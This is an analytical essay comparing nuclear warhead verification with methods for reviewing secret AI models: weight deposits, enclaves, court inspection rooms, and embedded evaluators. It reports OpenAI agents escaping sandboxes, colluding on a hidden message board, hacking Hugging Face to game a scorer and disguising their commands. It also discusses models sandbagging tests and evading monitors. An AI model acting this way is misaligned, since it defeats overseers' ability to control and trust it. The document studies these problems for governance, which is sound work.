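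A more serious failure came later that month. OpenAI had given the newspapers two virtual machines, or simulated computers, for running their searches. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder*, OpenAI engineers erased the contents of one of them on 14 November, and the newspapers had to redo weeks of work. OpenAI disputed this account. Mealey's *OpenAI Disputes Claim It Ruined News Plaintiffs AI Search Results* (2024) reports that the two sides argued over whether the company had deleted evidence or merely reformatted it, so that the newspapers could run the searches again.

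The reviewers had stored their results on a machine that the other side controlled, regardless of what happened to the files. A panel reviewing an AI system could avoid this by copying its permitted statistics and search logs at the end of each day to a computer the developer could not alter. Before each transfer, the developer would have to check that the logs contained no secret data.

The court has allowed far more of ChatGPT's output to leave OpenAI's control. eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* describes an order to produce 20 million conversations with personal details removed. OpenAI had offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations, or to provide general statistics, but the New York Times refused (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*). The offer resembled an information barrier and had the usual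 weakness that the newspaper would have had to trust OpenAI's search. In March 2026 the judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*). She postponed a decision on the plaintiffs' request to penalise the company.

On 2 November 2026, Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on the main dispute, which is whether the training was legal as "fair use". By then they were asserting rights in 10.8 million works.

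### Depositing a model's weights

Inspection rooms let reviewers see what the owner has on the day of the visit. A panel might also want to test a model again later, for example after researchers discover a dangerous ability that the original tests missed. By then, the developer may have replaced or deleted the model. A commitment would stop the developer from substituting another file but would not make them keep the original. If a custodian held a copy of the weights, the panel could still test the original model.

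Nobody seems to have published a proposal for depositing weights specifically so that reviewers can retest them, though two proposals come close. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a public trust that supplies training data and checks how developers use it. The trust could send a fingerprint of the finished weights to the company that rents computers to the developer, and that company would check that the deployed model matched. This would catch a developer that secretly continued training on other data. If the developer used its own computers, the trust might need to hold an encrypted copy of the weights. According to the paper, the trust can do little if only the developer has the final weights.

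*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a third party hold the key to a model's weights instead of the weights themselves. Under this scheme, called "model locking", chips encrypt the weights during training, and the developer needs the third party's approval to decrypt and deploy them. Several parties could share the power to approve. Model locking is meant to control a model's release. It would not guarantee that the model could be tested later, because the developer could still delete the encrypted file.

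A deposit would take up little space. At two bytes per weight, a model with 200 billion weights takes up 400 gigabytes and fits on one ordinary drive. The custodian would also need the program that runs the model, its settings and any hidden instructions, because without them a later test might give different results. Developers update their models often, so the parties would have to decide which versions to deposit.

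The small size also makes a deposit easy to steal. Suppose that thieves have a 2 per cent chance each year of stealing the weights from the developer, and an independent 2 per cent chance of stealing them from the custodian. A deposit would raise the chance of theft over five years from about 10 per cent to about 18 per cent.

Encryption could remove most of the added risk. The developer, the custodian and the panel could each hold part of the key, and any two parts would unlock the file. The custodian and the panel could then run a test even if the developer refused. If each part had an independent 2 per cent chance of theft in a year, the chance that at least two would be stolen would be about 0.1 per cent. But testing the weights would require decrypting them, which would expose them again unless the test ran in a secure enclave or a similarly protected building. *Open Problems in Technical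 AI Governance* (2024) lists theft of the weights by auditors as an unsettled risk even for audits that use enclaves or cryptographic proofs.

A deposit would not solve the initialization problem either, because the panel would still have to link the deposited file to both the training run and the public service. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests repeating parts of the training, then comparing the fingerprint of the final weights with that of the deployed model. In 2025 it estimated that the technology to confirm that the same model was trained, tested and deployed was one to four years away.

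## Outside evaluators with access to AI companies' private records

AI companies have begun to try a looser arrangement than the inspection room. Outside evaluators read confidential records, question staff, and publish their conclusions without revealing the confidential information behind them. The evaluators themselves act as the information barrier, much as a Livermore physicist did in the 2008 US–UK exercise. The public has to judge their report without seeing the evidence.

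### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environments, coordinated on an unauthorised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 29 July OpenAI (2026) announced that METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, would assess the models' behaviour and publish the terms of their engagement.

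*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes work by three people, two from METR and one from Redwood. They had planned a single two-day visit to OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for six days in all. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits to run OpenAI's models.

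The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they worked together, whether they hid their actions, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The evaluators could not examine whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, how it arose in training, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. The agents compromised more of OpenAI's systems after 13 July, but that was also out of scope.

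Wijk and colleagues concluded that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers.

### Checking whether the records were complete

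The evaluators worked mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work. The transcripts included each agent's raw chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works out what to do. The evaluators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for any further data. They also could not run the internal research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

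For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the evaluators pointed out the gaps this might leave, OpenAI gave them 1,196 more, some duplicates, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To check this larger set, the evaluators took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the transcript each came from. They estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. Many transcripts had small gaps, so the evaluators could see only a little over 90 per cent of the activity.

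This resembles the random checks of a training record, but OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so comparing them would not reveal an exchange that someone had removed from both. OpenAI assured the evaluators that the transcripts were unredacted, and they noticed nothing to suggest otherwise.

The agents had also tampered with the evidence. In at least 96 transcripts, an agent appeared to run one command while it ran another. The evaluators found only small, obvious tests of this kind but could not rule out subtler cases. By 19 July the agents had gained administrative control of the computers that held the message board, and OpenAI did not copy the board until the next day. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had altered the copy in any important way, but could not rule it out.

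The transcripts were also long, many of them running to millions of tokens. If they averaged two million, a person reading 400 tokens a minute would need about 54 working years to read all 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI's models could in principle process the same text in under seven minutes at 400 million tokens a minute, the highest speed OpenAI allowed the evaluators.

The evaluators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents under investigation. One copy overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it did not make clear that an agent's conduct had been malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues spot-checked its work but could not rule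 out that it had lied to them.

In warhead verification terms, the host had supplied the inspectors' instrument, and the inspectors could not authenticate it. They had little choice but to use it, since three people could not have covered so much material in six days without it.

### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the evaluators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other information that was not already public. The evaluators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public version, so the evaluators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some figures, such as the size of the agents' budgets, and some background on how it had trained and used the internal model.

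The evaluators stated on the first page of their report that, except where they had noted it, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions." This reassures readers who can't see the missing text, but it covers only what OpenAI took out of the report, not evidence that OpenAI never handed over or questions that it ruled out beforehand. The evaluators also did not see OpenAI's own report on the incident before it came out, so they could not vouch for it.

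OpenAI commented on the drafts too, and the evaluators changed the structure, emphasis and tone as well as making corrections. In a footnote, they acknowledge that METR depends on good working relationships with companies. They knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after an incident, and they write that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions. The admission is unusually frank, but readers cannot tell how much difference those decisions made, so the distinction that researchers at King's College London drew between trust and confidence applies here too.

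A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* criticized OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American air crashes, and wanted the law to require this if companies refused. OpenAI improved the investigation by inviting the evaluators back and giving them more data, but that was also OpenAI's decision.

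### Withheld passages in Anthropic's risk reports

METR had already tried a narrower version of this with Anthropic. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage, meaning actions the models take on their own that could contribute to a later catastrophe. METR (2025) reviewed an unredacted copy of the report. Anthropic also shared an internal team's unredacted critique, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk. According to *Summary and comments on Anthropic’s pilot sabotage risk*, a commentary on LessWrong, METR also made sure the redactions were justified and verified the claims that the redacted evidence was supposed to support.

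In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) assessed the redactions by several criteria, including their general scope and whether it agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them. It also tried to mark each place where its conclusions drew on non-public evidence, which lets a sceptical reader set those conclusions aside.

A company can have a good reason to redact text that matters a great deal. Suppose it argues that a model is safe because of a particular monitoring system, but redacts the explanation of how the system works. Publishing the explanation might help someone evade the monitoring, so hiding it is reasonable, but the whole argument depends on it. Readers therefore need to know both whether the redaction is justified and whether the evaluator thinks the hidden text is important. The August statement about OpenAI's redactions addressed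 importance, but an evaluator who only agrees with a company's reasons for secrecy has not done so.

Documents also change after the review. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 included a section on the danger that its models would automate AI research. METR's *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section* (2026) drew on a version with five passages that the public could not see, and on answers to more than two dozen questions. Because Anthropic was still planning revisions, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, and promised another if the final public text differed in a way that affected its opinions. Anthropic could publish a cryptographic commitment to the unredacted text that METR reviewed, which would at least prevent a later dispute about which version that was.

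### METR staff move into Anthropic

Each of these reviews dealt with one incident or document, and the company decided when to ask for it. But on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called on every leading AI company to give a team of outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others followed (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trained them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that "we will do the same" (Prothom Alo, *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*).

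Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. The arrangement excludes customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

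Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for its competitors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the company will generally try to share it if the issue is important enough, after an internal review. METR's team is bound by confidentiality agreements and keeps its work separate from the rest of METR, including colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic also expects evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it for money or operations.

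The publication terms are much stronger than those at OpenAI in August. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices, and can require redactions only in narrow categories it defined in advance. METR may publicly describe those redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. This gives Anthropic a reason to redact sparingly.

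Only METR has these rights so far. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three levels of access, with METR at the top. Evaluators at the middle level get less access than METR but may publish without permission. At the lowest level, organisations such as SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. If a company can block a review's publication, outsiders can't tell whether the favourable reviews they see are typical.

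Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the embedded evaluators had begun work by November, and he proposes making such arrangements a legal requirement. In mid-October, OpenAI had promised a similar arrangement but not yet put it in place, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Anthropic and OpenAI have also signed a voluntary White House agreement that calls for independent evaluation.

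Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison weakens Anthropic's case. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says that bank examiners have larger teams, rotating staff and decades of established procedure, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the METR team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. That seems likely, given how much trouble three evaluators had with one week's records. METR also lacks a bank regulator's power to compel cooperation.

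### People compared with a pass/fail instrument

The great advantage of human evaluators is that they can follow evidence nobody expected. At OpenAI, evaluators asked for the transcript of the first agent believed to have gained administrative control of the shared software store, and it showed that agents were already using a message board in June. On their third visit, they also realised that a word they had taken for the name of a project phase was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. Nobody could have programmed an instrument in advance to look for either.

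The same freedom makes people harder for a host to certify than a machine that shows only a light. The OpenAI investigation produced a 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Any sentence might have revealed a secret, so OpenAI wanted to read the report before publication. But a host that does this can also remove passages that are merely embarrassing. Defining in advance the categories of material that a host may remove, as Anthropic has done, is partly like agreeing in advance what the machine's light means, though someone still has to decide which sentences fall into those categories.

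Unlike the AVNG, people also can't clear their memories. METR's staff will still know Anthropic's secrets when they leave, and a confidentiality agreement lets the company punish a leak but may not prevent one. The company therefore still has an incentive to hide its most valuable information from evaluators, even when that information bears on safety.

The arrangement also lasts only as long as the host wants it to. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported the September commitment as permanent, but Amodei calls it voluntary. METR holds no Anthropic shares, but if the company shut it out, it would lose access that no other evaluator has to a comparable degree. METR also lacks the protection of a reciprocal treaty.

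Even a willing company might not be able to give evaluators from a rival state this kind of access. The Chinese government would be unlikely to let six Americans work inside a leading Chinese developer with company laptops and free access to its staff, and the US government would be just as unlikely to allow the reverse. Both governments would have to assume that some of the evaluators were spies. Enclave testing or a sealed instrument would require much less of them, provided they could agree beforehand on exactly what to test.

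## Where the warhead comparison holds for AI and where it fails

Warhead inspectors and AI reviewers have tried at least ten ways to learn about a secret object while its owner keeps the secret. These methods differ in what they can confirm, what they reveal, and how close anyone has come to relying on them.

| Case | Property confirmed | Secret protected | What the inspector must trust | Output | Stage reached |
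|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK–Norway instrument | Plutonium ratio above a threshold | Gamma-ray spectrum | Jointly designed electronics and software | Green or red light | Laboratory tests on plutonium |
| AVNG | Plutonium present, of the right grade and above a set mass | Exact ratio and mass | A machine built by the host's weapons laboratory | Yes/no lights | Demonstration in 2009 |
| TRIS | Match with a reference item | Gamma-ray template | The host's machine and the reference item | Match or no match | Tests on real weapons |
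| Bubble detectors | Match with a reference item | Image of the warhead's inside | The neutron source and the reference item | Flat bubble counts | Laboratory test with metal cubes |
| Secure enclave | Score on secret questions | Weights and questions | The chip maker and whoever holds the machine | A score | Pilot on a small Gemini model |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A committed model gave this answer | Weights | Mathematics and the checking software | An answer with a proof | Large public models |
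| Sampled re-execution | Declared training gives the recorded weights | Weights, code and data | A guarded cluster of computers | Match or mismatch | Small experiments |
| Huawei review centre | Quality and security of software | Source code | Vetted staff, and that the code matches the product | Published annual report | In operation from 2010 |
| Court inspection room | Presence of articles in training data | The rest of the data | OpenAI's duty to produce the right files | Notes and approved extracts | Used in lawsuits |
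| Outside evaluators | Causes of an incident, or a company's risk claims | Internal records | The evaluators, and that the records are complete | Redacted report | Used at OpenAI and Anthropic |

No treaty has adopted any of the machines for verifying warheads. Only the last three arrangements in the table are in use, and in those, people read the secrets and then write about them. Courts and governments could set these up without waiting for engineers, and their questions were too open-ended for a machine that only shows a coloured light.

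Using information barriers for AI requires the same assumptions that warhead engineers made: that an agreed test can answer the question, that the object tested is the one that matters, that both sides can trust the equipment, that the answer gives away little, and that someone can act on it. Some of these assumptions are much less likely to hold for AI.

### A low score is easier to fake than plutonium

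The INF Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. The two carried different arrangements of warheads, so experts developed a detector that could tell them apart by the neutrons they emitted, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* recounts. This was a good test because the neutrons came from the warheads, whose arrangement distinguished the banned missile from the permitted one, and because a missile emits the same neutrons whether or not an inspector is present.

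In most of the warhead tests in the table, the host has to show that something is present. To pass off a dummy, the host would have to find a material that imitates plutonium, which is hard. A developer whose model must score below a limit has to show that an ability is absent, and a capable model can seem to lack the ability by giving wrong answers.

Suppose the limit is 55 per cent on a four-option multiple-choice test, and the model could score 75 per cent. If it detects that half the questions belong to a test and answers those at random, it will average 25 per cent on them and 75 per cent on the rest. Its overall score will be 50 per cent, so the light will turn green even with a perfectly working enclave and a genuine attestation.

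A developer could train a model to behave this way, or the model might learn to without anyone intending it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test rather than hide an ability, but the episode shows that a model can treat its own examination as a problem to solve, which a warhead can't do.

Keeping the questions secret helps, but a model could still detect that it is being tested. The panel could disguise its questions as ordinary customers' requests. It could also briefly retrain a copy of the model on similar problems inside the enclave, since this should raise the score faster if the model has the skill but isn't using it than if it lacks the skill. Even then, the panel could report only that the model scored below 55 per cent under certain conditions, because a low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks a skill than a high score is that it has one.

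The parties could choose something easier to measure, such as training compute. In an August 2026 article for War on the Rocks, Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, considers this defensible for now because a large training run is a visible industrial event. But he regards compute as a warning indicator, not a measure of capability. If developers halved the computing needed for a given level of ability every year, a limit of 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations would, after three years, permit a model that would take 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations to train today. Models can also gain abilities without a new training run by using more computing for each answer. The limit could therefore gradually stop restraining developers even if inspectors measured training compute accurately.

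### Copies, updates and internal models

A warhead is in one place at a time and has to be moved in a guarded vehicle, whereas a model's weights are a file that can be copied over a network while the original stays in place. Copying a 400-gigabyte model over a 10-gigabit-per-second link would take a little over five minutes.

AI reviewers have one advantage over warhead inspectors because they can require a cryptographic fingerprint to match exactly, whereas TRIS had to allow for differences between genuine weapons. But even a harmless update changes the fingerprint. If a developer updates its model every two weeks and the panel tests only the first version each year, the panel will never have seen the fingerprints of 25 of the year's 26 versions. The panel can test every update, or it can agree with the developer on a tolerance for changes too small to matter.

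An exact match between two files also shows nothing about a third, so a good check on the declared file may lead a cheat to use an undeclared one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had a similar problem with nuclear sites. From the 1970s it inspected the facilities that states declared, and according to Mauricio Baker's 2023 study, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, no state tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under these inspections. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all pursued weapons in secret facilities, which the inspections repeatedly missed. Baker reports that several experts explain this by saying the system's designers expected intelligence agencies to find such places, though the experts offer little evidence.

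AI companies already have models that the public never sees, such as the internal model that most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on. Even a perfect system for confirming that customers were using a reviewed model would have missed that model.

The best reply is that models need chips, and large numbers of chips are hard to hide. Daley notes that a training cluster draws power, needs cooling and depends on a concentrated supply chain. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines 24 of the agency's tools and suggests an AI version of its itemised lists of nuclear material, in which developers would report every chip, server and storage unit in a data centre. She rates its feasibility as low for now because no body has the power to demand such lists. She is more hopeful about a public database of news, patents and shipping records,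 modelled on one the IAEA updates twice a day, because nobody would need a developer's permission to build it.

These measures work better for huge training runs than for small projects. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* warns that research on AI requires relatively few chips, and running a copied model generally takes far fewer chips than training it. A panel can therefore be fairly confident about the file it is reviewing but much less confident about the developer's other files. Warhead inspectors have the same difficulty with undeclared warheads, but building another warhead takes far longer than copying a model.

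### Equipment too complex to take apart

MIT's warhead team kept its counting circuit to about 500 parts so that an inspector could examine them all. An advanced AI chip has billions of transistors, so a panel has little hope of authenticating one by taking it apart.

The panel would also have to trust the program that both sides approved. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) stresses that an attestation is evidence that certain code ran, not that the code enforced the right disclosure rules. If both sides overlook a flaw that lets the test program release part of the weights, the attestation will still be valid. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is right that people can inspect code "down to the byte" and write it to remember nothing, neither of which is true of a human inspector. But they can inspect every byte and still not understand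 what the program does as a whole.

How much this matters depends on who might attack the equipment. Harack considers existing enclaves probably good enough for commercial models, but thinks it might be "foolhardy" to rely on them if the United States or China tried hard to break in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a gap between the attestation that cloud companies sell and attestation that could resist a state with physical access to the machine, a gap that "remains substantial but is narrowing". *OVIG* (2026), which proposes checking training by comparing gradients, treats hardware attestation as important but incomplete, because recent research has found that AI programs on trusted hardware can still be attacked through the chip or its host machine. A national panel reviewing a company in its own country can probably accept today's enclaves, but two rival governments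 probably can't.

AI review is in principle easier than warhead inspection in one respect, because reviewers may eventually not have to trust the host's chips. A model's answer is the result of a calculation, so a zero-knowledge proof can replace trust in the hardware that ran it. Warhead inspectors will always have to trust some detector, because no calculation can show that a closed container holds plutonium.

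Inspectors could also measure the chips from outside, for example with the network taps described in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. A power meter is simpler still. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calculates how much undeclared work a host could hide from one. The worst-case amount is about 20 times as high when the inspector knows only the power reading and the host's declared number format as when the inspector can also rely on further checks and assumptions. One of those checks is to repeat the declared work on the inspector's own hardware, but the result applies to the host's hardware only to the extent that the two are similar. The meter is easy to trust, but the inspector can't get a precise estimate from it unless the host reveals more about the work it did.

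### Ten answers can locate a secret number

An inspector who could move the threshold would halve the possible range of a secret number with each answer. If that number were the total computing used to train a model, ten answers would narrow the range to 1/1,024 of its original size, and twenty would narrow it to less than a millionth.

Fixing the thresholds beforehand greatly limits what the answers reveal. If the parties agree on ten evenly spaced thresholds, the answers can only place the total in one of 11 intervals, because a total above one threshold is also above all the lower ones. If the test never makes a mistake, asking ten times about a single threshold reveals no more than asking once.

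A regular programme of tests would release more information. *ZK-SR117* (2026) works through a similar case, in which a bank proves to its supervisor that a secret lending model meets certain fairness limits. Each pass/fail answer leaks at most one bit, so if the bank proves *k* properties in each of *T* periods, outsiders learn at most *T* × *k* bits. An AI panel that ran five tests a month for two years would therefore release at most 120 bits. The real figure would probably be lower, because many of the answers would be about the same model and would overlap.

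*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that limiting how much information leaks does not limit the worst harm the leak could do, because even a tiny channel can carry the one fact that matters most. Suppose the panel tests whether models can find serious flaws in software and publishes which ones exceed the permitted level. From that one bit about each model, a foreign intelligence service could learn whose weights to steal first. Zero-knowledge methods do not remove this danger, because they hide everything "beyond what the claim itself reveals" (*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, 2026), and here the claim is the sensitive part.

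The way a test runs can reveal information beyond its result. For example, if a warhead detector finishes counting early, observers can infer that the source is strong. Song deals with this by listing everything that his proof system for commercial AI models is allowed to leak. The list includes the length of a model's hidden reasoning, the timing of its replies, and the dates of updates and outages. It deliberately excludes a running count of requests, presumably because customers could use it to estimate how busy the company was.

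*Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* describes a comparable leak at scientific laboratories, where the timing of jobs on shared instruments can expose a research strategy even if nobody sees the data. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) finds that accurate transcripts of AI oversight can gradually disclose hidden information, and recommends counting what people learn when someone stops a check early. For example, if an enclave test stopped only when a model was too big for the memory, everyone would learn something about the model's size.

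Daley worries about what a rival could infer by combining small pieces of information. A series of harmless-looking attestations might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and the rival could compare them with satellite images, hiring and power use. It could also store the records and analyse them years later with better AI. He therefore wants monitoring systems to have "filterability", meaning that the inspected party can verify what the inspector collected, kept and passed on, instead of relying on the inspector's promise to ignore unrelated information.

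Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that demonstrated a way to measure and reduce leakage in six limited verification tasks, but he does not think it shows that a whole monitoring system could withstand a hostile state. An auditor can disprove a claim of privacy by finding an attack that works, but can't prove the claim by showing that every known attack fails, because someone may invent a better one.

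### Why biological weapons never got inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing verification system. Negotiators tried to add one through a protocol, but the talks failed, partly over commercial confidentiality and partly over disputes about biodefence and export controls. Daley illustrates the confidentiality problem with a fermenter, which may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, in a building full of valuable processes unrelated to weapons. An inspector may have to see those processes to rule out biological agents.

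Missile silos, by contrast, are large and immobile and have no civilian use. Daley places AI data centres between the silo and the fermenter. The centres are fairly easy to find, but the same chips may serve customers, scientists and spies. A company worried about its trade secrets could oppose AI inspections for the same reasons as a fermenter's owner.

The nuclear industry had similar fears and accepted inspections anyway. According to Baker, states worried that IAEA inspectors would conduct industrial espionage, and Japan pressed for especially strict rules on what inspectors could disclose. Countries without nuclear weapons also feared that inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage. The nuclear-weapon states eased that fear by volunteering their own commercial plants for inspection. The IAEA reports no substantiated case of unauthorised disclosure since 1970. This is the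 agency's own account, but it covers a very large amount of confidential information. Leading AI companies might likewise accept review more readily if their competitors had to accept it too.

### Most alarms may be false

Suppose a panel carries out 1,000 checks on AI developers and two of them involve real violations. The test detects 95 per cent of violations and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of honest cases. The panel should expect 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 real alarms and 998 × 0.01 = 9.98 false ones. The chance that a given alarm is real is

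1.9 ÷ (1.9 + 9.98) = 16 per cent

A panel that accused a developer after every alarm would be wrong about five times in six, even though the test sounds very accurate. The share of false alarms depends heavily on how common violations are. If 200 of the 1,000 checks involved violations, 96 per cent of alarms would be real. Nobody knows the true violation rate for AI, so a panel would have to act without it.

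Repeating the test after an alarm can expose a false alarm only if its causes don't recur. An honest developer might use an unusual training method that triggers the alarm every time. The table compares a single test with two ways a repeat might turn out.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Real alarms | False alarms | Chance an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One positive test | 1.9 | 10.0 | 16% |
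| Two positive tests, with independent errors | 1.8 | 0.1 | 95% |
| Two positive tests, when half the false alarms have a lasting cause | 1.8 | 5.0 | 26% |

The panel should therefore change something for the second test, such as the questions, the equipment or the people running it. Repeating the test also makes detection slightly less likely, because a violation has to trigger two alarms.

If the second test also gives an alarm, the developer will have to reveal more to clear itself, in stages the parties could agree on in advance. The developer might first disclose which section of the test caused the alarm, then a score rounded to the nearest ten points. A few vetted reviewers would read the records in a controlled room only if this failed to settle the matter. In the worst case in the table, about seven of the 1,000 checks would get that far, and about five of those would involve innocent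 developers. Staged disclosure spares nearly everyone else, but some honest companies would still give up secrets because of a quirk in the test.

The panel can also look at other evidence before it accuses anyone. Krawec attributes much of the IAEA's success to comparing three streams of information: what states report, what its inspectors measure, and what it learns from other sources. A green or red light would likewise be one piece of evidence among several. A cheating host may easily defeat one test but still struggle to keep its chip purchases, power bills and public statements consistent with the lie.

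The panel needs to be able to report that compliance is "not established", because the evidence will sometimes be insufficient. At the US–UK measurement session in 2005, specialists could answer "cannot tell". The IAEA does something similar on a large scale. Baker reports that 132 states had accepted the agency's strongest form of inspection in 2021, and that for 60 of them it had not finished evaluating whether they had undeclared nuclear material or activities. The figure was 62 of 131 the year before the pandemic began, so the pandemic did not cause the backlog. The inspection system has kept working with almost half of these evaluations unfinished.

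A developer with something to hide would prefer a finding of "not established" to one of "violation," and could aim for it by losing records or answering slowly. The rules therefore have to specify what happens while a claim remains unestablished. If the claim is that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the default could be to withhold release until the panel is satisfied. Reviews also need to be quick because, as Daley observes, a finding can't serve as a warning once a developer has trained and copied a forbidden model. He recommends monitoring during training, a quick way to challenge suspicious results, and consequences that increase in steps.

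An independent panel would also be unusual in arms control. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examines 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements. In two-party agreements, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 cases. Agreements among more states used outside bodies more often, but still in only 21 per cent of cases, and another 26 per cent used a body created by the treaty. For the near future, *Who Watches?* recommends that governments oversee AI laboratories directly while states prepare for an international inspectorate. A government can punish a company that ignores a finding, which an expert panel usually can't do on its own.

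### Baker's track record and Daley's feedback loop

Baker's 2023 study is the more hopeful reading of the nuclear experience. He examines agreements to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, limit American and Russian arsenals, and ban tests. For each kind of agreement, the strongest widely used verification system has had no known major failure. The network that monitors for nuclear explosions, for example, detected all six of North Korea's known tests. Baker concludes that suitable preparations could reduce the foreseeable problems of verifying AI training to ones that states managed in the nuclear case.

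Those preparations are substantial. Engineers would have to develop secure and affordable ways to check AI chips without exposing their users' data. States would also need to start with a limited system that they could expand quickly once they had the political will. Every strong nuclear verification system began as a weaker one. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before inspections of long-range missiles, where more was at stake.

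The record of nuclear verification is weaker support for verifying AI than it first appears, as Baker partly acknowledges. The strongest systems faced very few known attempts at serious cheating, so they have been tested little. Baker also limits his argument to training on large numbers of specialised chips, verified through mechanisms built into the chips. More importantly, the systems that succeeded did not depend on information barriers. Inspectors measured civilian nuclear material, listened for explosions, and counted warheads on missiles under soft covers that hid their shape. The record is good evidence that states will let inspectors in under strict rules, but very little evidence that rivals would trust a sealed machine's readings of an object nobody may see.

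Daley expects the difficulties to worsen one another. A state that fears espionage restricts what inspectors may collect, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. The other side's politicians then demand closer inspection, which makes the first state more afraid of espionage. Better technology does not necessarily help, since AI that finds more violations can also extract more secrets from the same data. Daley also doubts that AI rivals have the motive for restraint that nuclear rivals sometimes had. Some arms agreements depended on each side accepting that the other could destroy it, whereas a country that expects AI to bring it a lasting monopoly may see no reason to warn its competitors.

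He also does not think engineers can decide how much verification is enough. Opponents of a nuclear test ban pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces it would leave. Opponents chose the assumptions that made cheating look easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be. People who dislike an AI agreement could likewise choose assumptions that make every weakness in an enclave or a power meter look easy to exploit.

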